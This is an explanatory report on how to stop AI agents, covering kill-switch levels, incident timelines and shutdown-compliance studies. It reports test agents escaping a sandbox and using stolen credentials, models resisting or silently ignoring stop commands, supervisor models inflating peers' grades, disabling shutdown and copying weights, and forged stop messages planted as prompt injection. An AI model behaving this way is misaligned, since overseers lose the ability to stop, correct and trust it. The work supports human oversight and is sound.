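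Designers can often restrict what a system does instead of stopping it completely. Cruise's self-driving cars had five levels of response to faults. A car with a minor fault could work until the end of its shift. With a more serious fault, it finished its trip under stricter limits, and with worse faults it pulled over or steered out of a junction while slowing down. It stopped in its lane only when it had lost its main driving functions entirely. Similarly, an agent whose approval service has failed could keep reading files and drafting messages while the harness blocks deletions and payments until the service is back.

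## Stopping AI agents that run across many services

An agent's program may run on one company's computer while its model runs in a second company's data centre and its accounts are held with a dozen others, so no single switch controls all of them. Suppose the warehouse company lets its agent order supplies, pay invoices and email hauliers as well as move stock. The agent's program runs on a rented cloud computer and sends each prompt to the AI company that runs the model. If the agent starts ordering thousands of unwanted pallets, staff can stop it at several points, but most of these leave something running.

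### Where a stop can act

Feldgoise and colleagues sort kill switches by level, from the hardware and buildings an AI system needs to the software and networks through which it acts. At every level, someone has the technical control to carry out a stop, but it may not be the company that developed or owns the system. The table divides the warehouse agent's case into eight levels. A session is one task and the history the model works from, a process is a running program, and an endpoint is the network address where customers reach a model.

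| Level | Who controls it | What a stop halts | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The warehouse company or the AI company | One call to the model | The harness, which may send the request again |
| Session | The warehouse company | One task | Other sessions, and orders already sent |
| Process | The warehouse company or its cloud provider | The harness | Programs that the harness started, and scheduled jobs |
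| Credential | The service that accepts it | Access to one account | Access to every other account |
| Network | The warehouse company, its cloud provider or an internet provider | Traffic to the blocked addresses | Programs on the agent's own computer, and traffic by other routes |
| Model endpoint | The AI company | All use of the model at that address | Customers' harnesses, and copies of the model elsewhere |
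| Chip | The data centre's operator | Whatever runs on that chip | The same model on other chips |
| Data-centre power | The operator | Everything in the building | Other data centres, and customers' computers |

Staff can cancel a request quickly, but many harnesses, the software that runs agents, automatically retry it as if the network had failed. A credential must be revoked at the service that accepts it. If staff only delete the key to the company's bank account from the agent's computer, any copy elsewhere still works until the bank rejects it. Cutting a data centre's mains supply may not stop an agent at first, because batteries and generators take over.

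Stops at the same level can also be narrow or broad. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a network stop, which can block one address or cut the connections between many. Broad stops tend to do more collateral damage, so they recommend using the least disruptive stop that will end the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model, blocking that person's address or account may be enough. An agent that has escaped from a closed environment without its operator noticing may require several broad stops at once, and the owners of those stops would have to coordinate.

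Stopping only the faulty agent takes time because staff must first find it. Suppose one of 100 agents is placing unwanted orders that cost the company $2,000 a minute, and halting all 100 would cost $500 a minute in lost work. If the search takes 20 minutes, the company loses $40,000 by leaving the agents running and $10,000 by halting them all first.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unapproved actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organizations to be able to halt agents immediately and, where necessary, restrict their access to the network and the model. Without the model, the agent's program, or harness, gets no new instructions, but it needs network access to carry out existing ones on outside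 services. The NCSC also recommends separating the harness, its supporting services and the model where possible, so that it is easier to stop one without the others.

DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the same advice also calls for the agent's instructions to make clear when it must stop and ask a person for approval. That is worth doing, but a similar instruction did not protect Lemkin's database. Another approach is to give agents less to do. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with other agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Under that rule, the warehouse agent would not be paying invoices, so a slow stop would matter less.

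### What keeps running

Stopping the harness does not necessarily stop the programs it started, called child processes. If the agent launched a script that monitors a supplier's prices and buys when they fall, the operating system may let the script keep running after the harness stops. Staff can avoid this by running the agent inside a container or virtual machine and shutting that down.

The agent may have scheduled work for later. A job that reorders packing tape at 6 a.m. every day needs only a timer, so it can keep running after the model and the harness are shut down. Instructions can also wait in a queue. If the agent has queued 500 purchase orders and another program sends ten a minute, orders will keep going out for up to 50 minutes after the agent stops.

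Cloud services often restart programs that end unexpectedly. This is useful after a crash, but it may also start a new harness within seconds of a supervisor ending the old one, so automatic restart has to be turned off first.

An agent's credentials can keep working after the agent stops. Any other program with a copy keeps its access until the credentials expire or the service revokes them. At one action every two seconds, a credential with an hour left allows 1,800 more actions, and one with a year left allows nearly 16 million. The NCSC therefore advises short-lived credentials. It also tells organizations to include keys, permissions and logged-in sessions when estimating how much damage an agent could do. Short lifetimes help only if nothing can renew the credential, so staff have to revoke the renewal key too.

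Copies of the model are the hardest to stop. A model consists of weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. An AI company can close its own endpoint, but it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Stopping a downloaded copy requires acting on the computers, networks or accounts it uses.

For the warehouse agent, staff could work through the leftovers in this order:

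1. Cut the agent's network access.
2. Turn off automatic restarts and scheduled jobs.
3. End the harness and every program it started.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials at each service.
5. Empty the queues and search for other copies.

Responders block the agent's network access first because that one change stops many actions at once. It does not affect orders already queued at a supplier, so someone may need to phone the supplier while colleagues carry out the other shutdown steps.

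### How a quiet dashboard misleads

After the stop, the dashboard may show "agents running: 0". If it counts heartbeats, the zero means only that no harness is sending them. The price-watching script never sent any, so the dashboard shows the same number whether the script has stopped or is still buying.

Seeing no activity after a shutdown is weak evidence that an agent has fully stopped if its leftover jobs run infrequently. If a job runs once a day at an unknown time, the chance of catching it during a ten-minute watch is 10 minutes in 1,440, or about 0.7%. Watching for a whole day would reveal it, but reading the list of scheduled jobs would be faster, provided the list is complete.

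A better dashboard uses records from the services that receive the agent's actions, such as the bank's payment records and the supplier's order records. It could show when someone ordered the stop, when the harness ended, and when each service last received anything from the agent's accounts. This works only if the agent has its own accounts, and the NCSC recommends a distinct identity for each agent. If the agent shares a login with the purchasing department, nobody can tell from the supplier's records whether an order at 3 p.m. came from a leftover script or an employee.

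### How many actions an agent takes before it stops

The time from the start of the trouble to a complete stop has four parts. Somebody has to detect the problem, somebody has to decide to stop the agent, the stop has to propagate to every place where the agent runs, and pending work has to finish or be cancelled:

T = detection + decision + propagation + completion

If *n* agents each take one action every *s* seconds and everything has stopped after *T* seconds, they take *nT*/*s* actions in that time. An agent that acts every two seconds takes 900 actions in 30 minutes, and 100 such agents take 90,000. The table shows one way the half hour might divide up, assuming the agents keep the same pace until the end.

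| Stage | Minutes | Actions by one agent | Actions by 100 agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detection | 12 | 360 | 36,000 |
| Decision | 10 | 300 | 30,000 |
| Propagation | 5 | 150 | 15,000 |
| Completion | 3 | 90 | 9,000 |
| Total | 30 | 900 | 90,000 |

A faster stop button shortens only the time the stop command takes to propagate. In this example, a button that worked instantly would prevent 150 of one agent's 900 actions, while an alarm that cut detection time to one minute would prevent 330.

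The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm, because most may be harmless, such as reading a file, while a single one can delete a database. The warehouse company can also reduce the harm without stopping the agents any faster. If the harness limits each agent to ten purchases an hour, 100 agents can make at most 1,000 purchases in those 30 minutes.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

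Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because a faulty trading program ran for about 45 minutes. No AI model was involved, but the stop failed in ways that could recur with AI agents. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, describes how a technician updated only seven of the eight servers that sent the company's orders to the market. The eighth still held old code, which a new type of order switched on. That code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept trading. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, at a rate of about 1,500 a second.

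Knight had an early chance to detect the fault. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named the order router and an error in it. Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account. The monitoring tool relied on people watching it and did not display the limits they were supposed to enforce. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where this one came from. Meanwhile, the router kept trading, and Knight had no procedure for halting it when it behaved abnormally.

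An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not linked it to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, counting both purchases and sales. They grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, so if they all passed through the account, they would have exceeded the limit almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some of one trading group's strategies.

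### Google's red button

During a Google Cloud outage in June 2025, Google took about 40 minutes to use a stop it had prepared in advance. The company's report on the outage, which the software company Ventrata copied to its status page, concerns a service that checks customers' requests against quotas and policies. When engineers added a new check to the service in May, they included a "red button" that could turn off the relevant part of the service. On 12 June, somebody entered a policy with blank fields, and the new code crashed when it read them. Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation that the faulty data had spread around the world within seconds.

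BTW Media's *One policy, every region* reports that engineers were investigating within two minutes and had found the cause within ten. The red button was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes, and the rollout was complete after about 40. Preparing and distributing the stop therefore took about three quarters of the time. Having the button ready in every region might have prevented most of that delay.

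Smaller regions began to recover once the rollout was complete. In one of the largest regions, so many copies of the service restarted together that they overloaded the system they depended on, and recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Restarting thousands of AI agents at once after a stop could cause a similar overload, which an operator might avoid by restarting them in batches.

According to BTW Media, Google took about an hour to post its first report on the outage because its system for informing customers depended on the cloud that had failed. A status page on separate equipment would cost more, but it would be available during such an outage.

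### Two models withdrawn in a day

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at the endpoint level. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that a US government order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. The order required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled the two models for every customer and left its other models available.

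The company did not publish a completion time. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that Claude's landing page showed one of the models as unavailable within hours. Both models were off for all customers by the evening of the next day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The withdrawal therefore took at most about a day, excluding the time taken by detection and the government's decision, which came before the letter.

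The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying. A company can't limit a shutdown to the users an order covers if it can't reliably identify them. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow weakness in Fable's safeguards did not justify recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The restrictions lasted more than two weeks. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reports that the company planned to start restoring access on 1 July.

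Withdrawing a model does not stop the customers' own software. A harness that gets no response from Fable may halt, but some developers set theirs to switch to another model when the first is unavailable. This setting keeps a business running during an outage, but it also lets an agent carry on when the model was withdrawn to stop it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got out and looked for solutions to their test tasks. One model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, was responsible for most of the activity. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

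| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders take the affected internal service offline and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume |
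| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and blocks the test from running |
| 23 July | Staff report that all work with the model's family has stopped |
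| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down another version from the same family |

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) relays Hugging Face's account that it cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. OpenAI's alert came six days later and concerned activity on its own systems. OpenAI staff connected the two incidents on 20 July, when they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

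The response on 5 July shows how a stop at one level can leave the problem in place. Responders closed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt the internal service, which also wiped the agents' shared messages. But agents were back at work on 7 July and found another way out early the next day. The response's leaders did not know how important the messages between agents were, so they dealt mainly with the damaged service.

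On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents could not have prevented this, because the keys still worked. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

The last version of the model turned up six days after the report that everything had stopped. OpenAI says it had low traffic, which may be why staff missed it. A list of every running copy would have been better evidence of a full shutdown than a lack of visible activity.

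Dubach reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions. At one action every two seconds per agent, that many would take one agent nearly ten hours and 100 agents about six minutes. The agents worked for days, so speed alone does not explain how far they got. Slow detection mattered more, as did a stop that staff could have used in June.

### Stops that people don't use

The alert on 27 June reached people who could act on it. They traced the activity to the test and found that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. The break-in at Hugging Face began two weeks later. Stopping that run might not have prevented it, since other runs used the same models, but further investigation at that point could have revealed much more. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*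 (2026) lists this episode among several warnings that were missed or not acted on.

People often leave a working stop unused, as the riders at Davis station did and as pilots do on most unstable approaches. Their reasons probably differ. A passer-by may not notice the button or may expect someone else to press it, while a pilot knows the rule but believes the landing will still work out. A better button would not have helped OpenAI's staff, who investigated the alert and judged the activity tolerable without the information another team had gathered in May.

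When staff are unsure, OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for top-priority alerts requires someone to make the case for continuing, rather than for stopping as before. The company is also working on software that would end a test automatically if nobody responds to an alert within a short time.

The half hour comes on top of the time needed to notify staff, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass before anyone paused anything, and 100 agents each acting every two seconds would take 180,000 actions. The company is developing tools that halt tests across all its systems by type of work, type of agent or task.

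OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, even an hour's delay would have left plenty of time. But this is the company's own estimate, made after it studied the incident in detail, and its monitors may be slower to detect new kinds of behaviour.

### Off-switches built into chips

Someone who has stolen AI chips, or is using them in a secret data centre, will not pull the plug on request. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that work only while they keep receiving permission. An "off" signal would be unreliable, Petrie argues, because it can't reach a chip that has no internet connection and is physically shielded. Nitzberg's idea of a message every minute relies on the same principle. Petrie's design works as follows:

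1. A small circuit in the chip, called a security block, generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes on to an authorizer.
2. The authorizer uses a secret key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The security block checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each authorized operation reduces the allowance by one.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block halts a function that the chip needs, such as addition or the routing of data.

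The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so a stolen chip that has been unplugged and moved needs a new licence.

Each chip would contain thousands of these blocks. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the parts of the chip around them, and then do the same for every other chip. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

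Other designs put the control in fewer places. Petrie had earlier proposed an off-switch in firmware, a chip's built-in software. Companies could introduce it sooner because it uses security features that chips already have, but an expert with physical access might defeat it at a single point. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares Petrie's security blocks with a design that relies on one separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. The single-processor design has fewer parts to design and check, but its security depends more on the enclosure.

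Spreading the blocks across the chip does not protect the authorizer's keys. Anyone who stole them could issue unlimited licences, and if someone destroyed every copy, all the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use a key. Extra copies make it less likely that all of them will be destroyed, but each one also has to be guarded.

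The keys would also give their holders power over everyone who depends on the chips. A government could use them to cut off a rival country or a company it disliked. Petrie leaves open who would decide, but suggests national regulators or the parties to an international agreement. Requiring several parties to agree makes abuse harder, but it lets any party whose consent is essential block a renewal.

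Collateral damage is hard to avoid because a licence covers the whole chip, not individual programs. If a dangerous agent and a hospital's software run on the same chip, the security block can only stop both. A network failure could also stop both by preventing new licences from arriving. Petrie therefore suggests that licences last for days, which leaves time to restore the connection or deliver new ones by satellite or on a storage device.

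That makes the off-switch slow. If the authorizer refused to renew a licence with three days left, an agent acting every two seconds could take almost 130,000 more actions. With Nitzberg's one-minute messages, it could take only about 30, but there would be more spurious stops. Long licences could still be useful against a thief who wants to run stolen chips for months. If an agent is emptying a bank account, the bank can revoke its credential much sooner than a long licence would expire.

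## Whether AI models comply with a stop command

A stop command typed into an agent's chat works only if the model complies. When a supervisor types "stop ordering pallets", the harness only adds the message to the text the model works from, and if the model's next output is another order, the harness will place it. Ending the harness or having the bank revoke the agent's credential doesn't require the model's cooperation.

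People still have reasons to send stop commands as text. The chat may be the only control available, and a cooperative model can finish a change it has started or list what it has left undone. Compliance also matters when a model has enough access to interfere with other ways of stopping it, as in the robot-dog experiment.

### Seven models and six stop messages

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how seven models respond to stop messages. They took recorded conversations in which an agent worked on a software task, cut each one off partway through, inserted a stop message and recorded the model's response. They blocked any further commands for the task, so a model could try to carry on but could not succeed.

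The conversations came from three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real software projects, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains real sessions between developers and coding agents. The tests used 50 tasks or sessions from each collection. Each of the seven models received six different messages at each of ten stopping points, which made 63,000 tests in total. One message simply told the model to stop. The others cited an emergency halt by a human overseer, a failure of the company's live systems, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task or a budget that had almost run out.

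Each message had a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Instructions in the conversation identified the trusted operator's key. The model could stop at once, postpone the stop or refuse it, and it could also ask the harness to check the signature. A model that stopped without checking the signature still complied.

The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model postponed, refused or issued more commands for its task.

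| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

A model's compliance in one setting is a poor guide to its compliance in another. Qwen complied more often than DeepSeek on SWE-bench but less often in the other two settings. Qwen's high rate of noncompliance on Terminal-Bench is also a problem because its weights are public, so its developer can't withdraw every copy.

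The percentages leave out replies that neither stopped nor continued the task, such as empty or garbled ones. These made up another 2.4% on SWE-bench, 6.0% on Terminal-Bench and 1.9% on SWE-chat. Such a reply does no harm by itself, but a harness may prompt the model again, and the agent could then continue the task. Counting these replies as failures raises the rates to about 3%, 10% and 3%.

Even low rates matter to someone who has to stop many agents at once. If each of 100 agents has a 1.4% chance of carrying on, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is:

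1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.76

An agent that keeps working after a stop command may not say so. Only 17% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and 29% on Terminal-Bench were explicit postponements or refusals. In most of the rest, the model issued its next command. A dashboard that counted only explicit refusals would therefore miss most of the failures on these two benchmarks. On SWE-chat, however, about 70% of non-compliant responses were explicit postponements or refusals.

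### Reasons the models gave

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort the non-compliant responses by stated reason. On Terminal-Bench, 39% called the stop message suspicious. Most of these came from Qwen, which seldom asked for a signature check when it found the message suspicious. Another 22% put the task first. On SWE-bench, about half gave no reason. A stated reason is weak evidence of what caused the behaviour, since it is only more text from the same model.

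Models complied most often when the message said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use the changes, perhaps because there was no longer a reason to finish. On SWE-bench, they complied least often with the budget warning. Kimi treated one such warning as a deadline and wrote that it had to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". The messages differed in more than the reason they gave, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reason.

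Models sometimes failed to comply with a stop command even after confirming that it was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61% of non-compliant responses came after a successful signature check, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. In one case, Kimi confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because it had finished a fix but not submitted it. Such cases were rare across all tests. On SWE-chat, models that had confirmed the signature failed to comply about 1.1% of the time.

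Some of these failures look more like misuse of the controls than defiance. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers could label, the model accepted the stop but selected "postpone", without asking for more time or mentioning unfinished work. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they listed postponing and refusing as available replies and did not specify that a genuine stop took priority over the task. An operator who wants unconditional stops should probably not offer those choices.

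### Genuine and forged stop requests

An agent also reads files, web pages and database results, any of which may contain text that looks like an order. If the model obeys that text, an outsider can influence the agent without authority over it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A forged stop message that the model obeys may only waste time if the agent is fixing a bug, but it could do harm if the agent is watching for fraudulent payments.

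To test this, Biyani and colleagues planted the overseer's halt message 32 times per model in data that the models read during Terminal-Bench tasks. The models had no way to check a signature. Biyani and colleagues also sent genuine stop requests without signatures, using all six messages. They counted it as an error if a model ignored a genuine request or stopped for a planted one.

| Model | Did not stop for genuine requests | Stopped for planted requests |
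|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Gemini stopped for most of the genuine requests and most of the planted ones. Qwen ignored every planted request, but it also ignored almost half of the genuine ones. A model that can't tell who sent a message can reduce one of these errors, obeying planted requests or ignoring genuine ones, by making more of the other. A compliance test that includes only genuine requests would therefore give a higher score to a model that stops for anyone.

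The trade-off is less severe when genuine and planted messages have the same wording. Models obeyed the overseer's halt message more readily than any other. When it was genuine, five of the seven models stopped every time, Fable 5 stopped in 96% of tests and Qwen in 82%. Fable 5 stopped for only one of the 32 planted copies, so it could distinguish genuine messages from copies fairly well by their location. But there were few tests of each kind, and a carefully written forgery might work better.

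Models from the same developer can also differ widely. In a smaller test on SWE-bench that used only the direct "stop now" message, without signatures, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of 50 tasks, while Opus 5 complied every time.

Signatures made most models more likely to stop for genuine stop requests. The published comparison somewhat overstates this benefit, because replies that neither stopped nor continued the task count as failures only in the tests without signatures. If they count as failures in both sets of tests, signatures reduced the failure rate on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 6% for Fable 5, from 29% to 6% for Kimi and from 48% to 26% for Qwen, but raised it from 7% to about 28% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's rate may have risen because the signature system required a more complicated reply format.

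The researchers did not test planted stop requests in a setup where the model could check signatures. Signatures prevent false stops only if the model checks them before stopping, and GPT-5.6-Sol checked in only 7% of Terminal-Bench tests. It would be safer for the harness to check the signature and carry out the stop itself. The model might still stop work on its own after reading a forged message, so it would also need instructions to ignore stop requests that the harness has not confirmed.

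### Palisade's experiments and ambiguous instructions

Earlier experiments by Palisade Research found much higher rates of resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models. Each model had a series of maths problems to solve. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the model's computer. The model could allow the shutdown and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown mechanism. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

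How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when they were not told to allow shutdown. Telling them to allow it in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%.

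Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, a set of instructions that is supposed to take precedence over the user's messages. But Schlatter and colleagues found that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt. A company that puts its stop rule there should therefore test it there.

Google DeepMind researchers thought the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times under each set of instructions. They used a stricter measure than Palisade, counting a trial as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

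| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance |
|---|---:|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one | 100% |

A model trying to preserve itself should have resisted more when threatened with replacement, but this one did not. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model. All three models complied every time when the order to shut down came after they had finished the task. These results are evidence against a strong survival drive, though the researchers did not rule out a weak one or claim that the instructions would work everywhere. Even in this test, 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

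Palisade's researchers largely agreed. They replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a general wish to survive, and that a drive to finish the task explained much of it. But they disagreed that clear instructions solve the problem, because some of the models they tested still resisted when shutdown was given priority over all other instructions. They argued that someone who searches long enough can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and that finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred.

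A small replication supports both sets of results. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which organizes AI safety projects, a participant ran o4-mini 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted shutdown in about 15% of trials with Palisade's instructions, compared with 23% in Palisade's own tests. It never resisted with the clearer instructions, which were modelled on Google DeepMind's, though with only 100 trials the true rate could still be around 3%.

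People still disagree about how reassuring the task-completion explanation is. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that resisting a stop to finish a task is the behaviour that worries people, because stopping gets in the way of almost any task. Clear instructions may suppress this behaviour in one situation without removing the underlying reasoning. One of the researchers replied that the experiment shows only a model trying to complete one assigned task, which is much narrower than a general tendency to preserve itself. Either way, an operator should state in advance that a stop takes priority, but shouldn't rely on that statement alone.

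### Models that protect other models

Some companies use one model to supervise another, so stopping the supervised model may depend on the supervisor's report. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether a supervising model would do its job if that led to the other model being shut down. They called the failure to do so "peer-preservation".

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a set-up in which seven models worked at a fictional company called OpenBrain. In some scenarios, a model had to grade another model's work, and an honest grade would lead to the other model's shutdown. In others, the model managed files that included the other model's weights. Its instructions did not include protecting the other model, but company documents described how well the two had worked together.

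All seven models sometimes protected their peer. They inflated its grades, disabled its shutdown mechanism or copied its weights to another server. Some graded honestly only when they had information suggesting people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good working history with the peer. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the shutdown was unethical. An open refusal also blocks the shutdown, but the supervisor then knows that someone else has to carry it out.

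According to Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026), some critics thought the study made the models seem too human, and others suspected that the models had recognized they were in a simulation. Yujin Potter, one of the researchers, responded that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome, not a motive. But the researchers had also suggested "something resembling AI solidarity" as a possible explanation, according to Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026), so readers understandably thought they were discussing motives.

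A later replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found the same general pattern in five of the models but could not confirm the size of the effect. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points. The original researchers also got different results when they retested the model, possibly because Google had changed it. The 99.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what the model would do today.

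The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low grade. Across four models, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. Loyalty among AI systems is therefore an unlikely explanation. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits better, though the experiment did not test for causes. More reasoning increased the protective behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, so it was not a reliable remedy.

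A stop mechanism is less reliable when it depends on a model's judgement. If the shutdown depends on a test score, ordinary software can often calculate the score and trigger the stop. If the grading needs judgement, a person can check a sample of the supervising model's grades.

### How closely the tests resemble real use

A model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested. It might comply because it expects people to judge its response, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also treat the shutdown as a puzzle to solve, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

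Google DeepMind found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro had no advance instruction about shutdown, its written reasoning in 33% of non-compliant trials included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the model was instructed to allow shutdown, far fewer trials were non-compliant, but 89% of those included such speculation. Many of the remaining failures may therefore reflect the artificial set-up, although a model could also mistake a real emergency for a puzzle.

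Inserting stop messages into real conversations can make tests more realistic. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models rate how much each conversation looked like a test, from 0 for real use to 1 for a test. SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the stop message and 0.79 after it, so the message made them look much more like tests. Even so, the final score was close to the 0.81 average for a separate set of real conversations. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench conversations scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The tested models may have judged the conversations differently.

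Scenarios can also push a model towards resistance. Kahn describes research that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 on earlier experiments in which models schemed to avoid shutdown. Many of the prompts in those experiments stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. Without such language, which companies rarely use in practice, the scheming almost disappeared. The peer-preservation prompts did not contain such language, so it can't explain those results. The peer-preservation researchers also ran one scenario in two harnesses that developers use, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still frequently copied its peer's weights, though the threatened peer was not real.

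Evidence from everyday use is less specific. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases (about 0.4%) in which the system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively or covertly, according to Rogelberg. These cases cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and the count does not show how often anyone told a system to stop.

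ShutdownMod also can't detect a model that would resist shutdown by hiding a mistake so that no one sends the stop message. The message always arrives, so such a model would score as fully compliant.

### Why an agent with a goal may resist

Theorists were writing about AI systems resisting shutdown before language models could act as agents. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a task and has a 90% chance of finishing if it keeps running, but no chance if someone stops it. Being stopped then reduces its expected score by 9 points. An agent that maximizes only that score will resist whenever resisting reduces it by less than 9 points, even if the agent places no value on survival itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", quoted in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean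 Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025).

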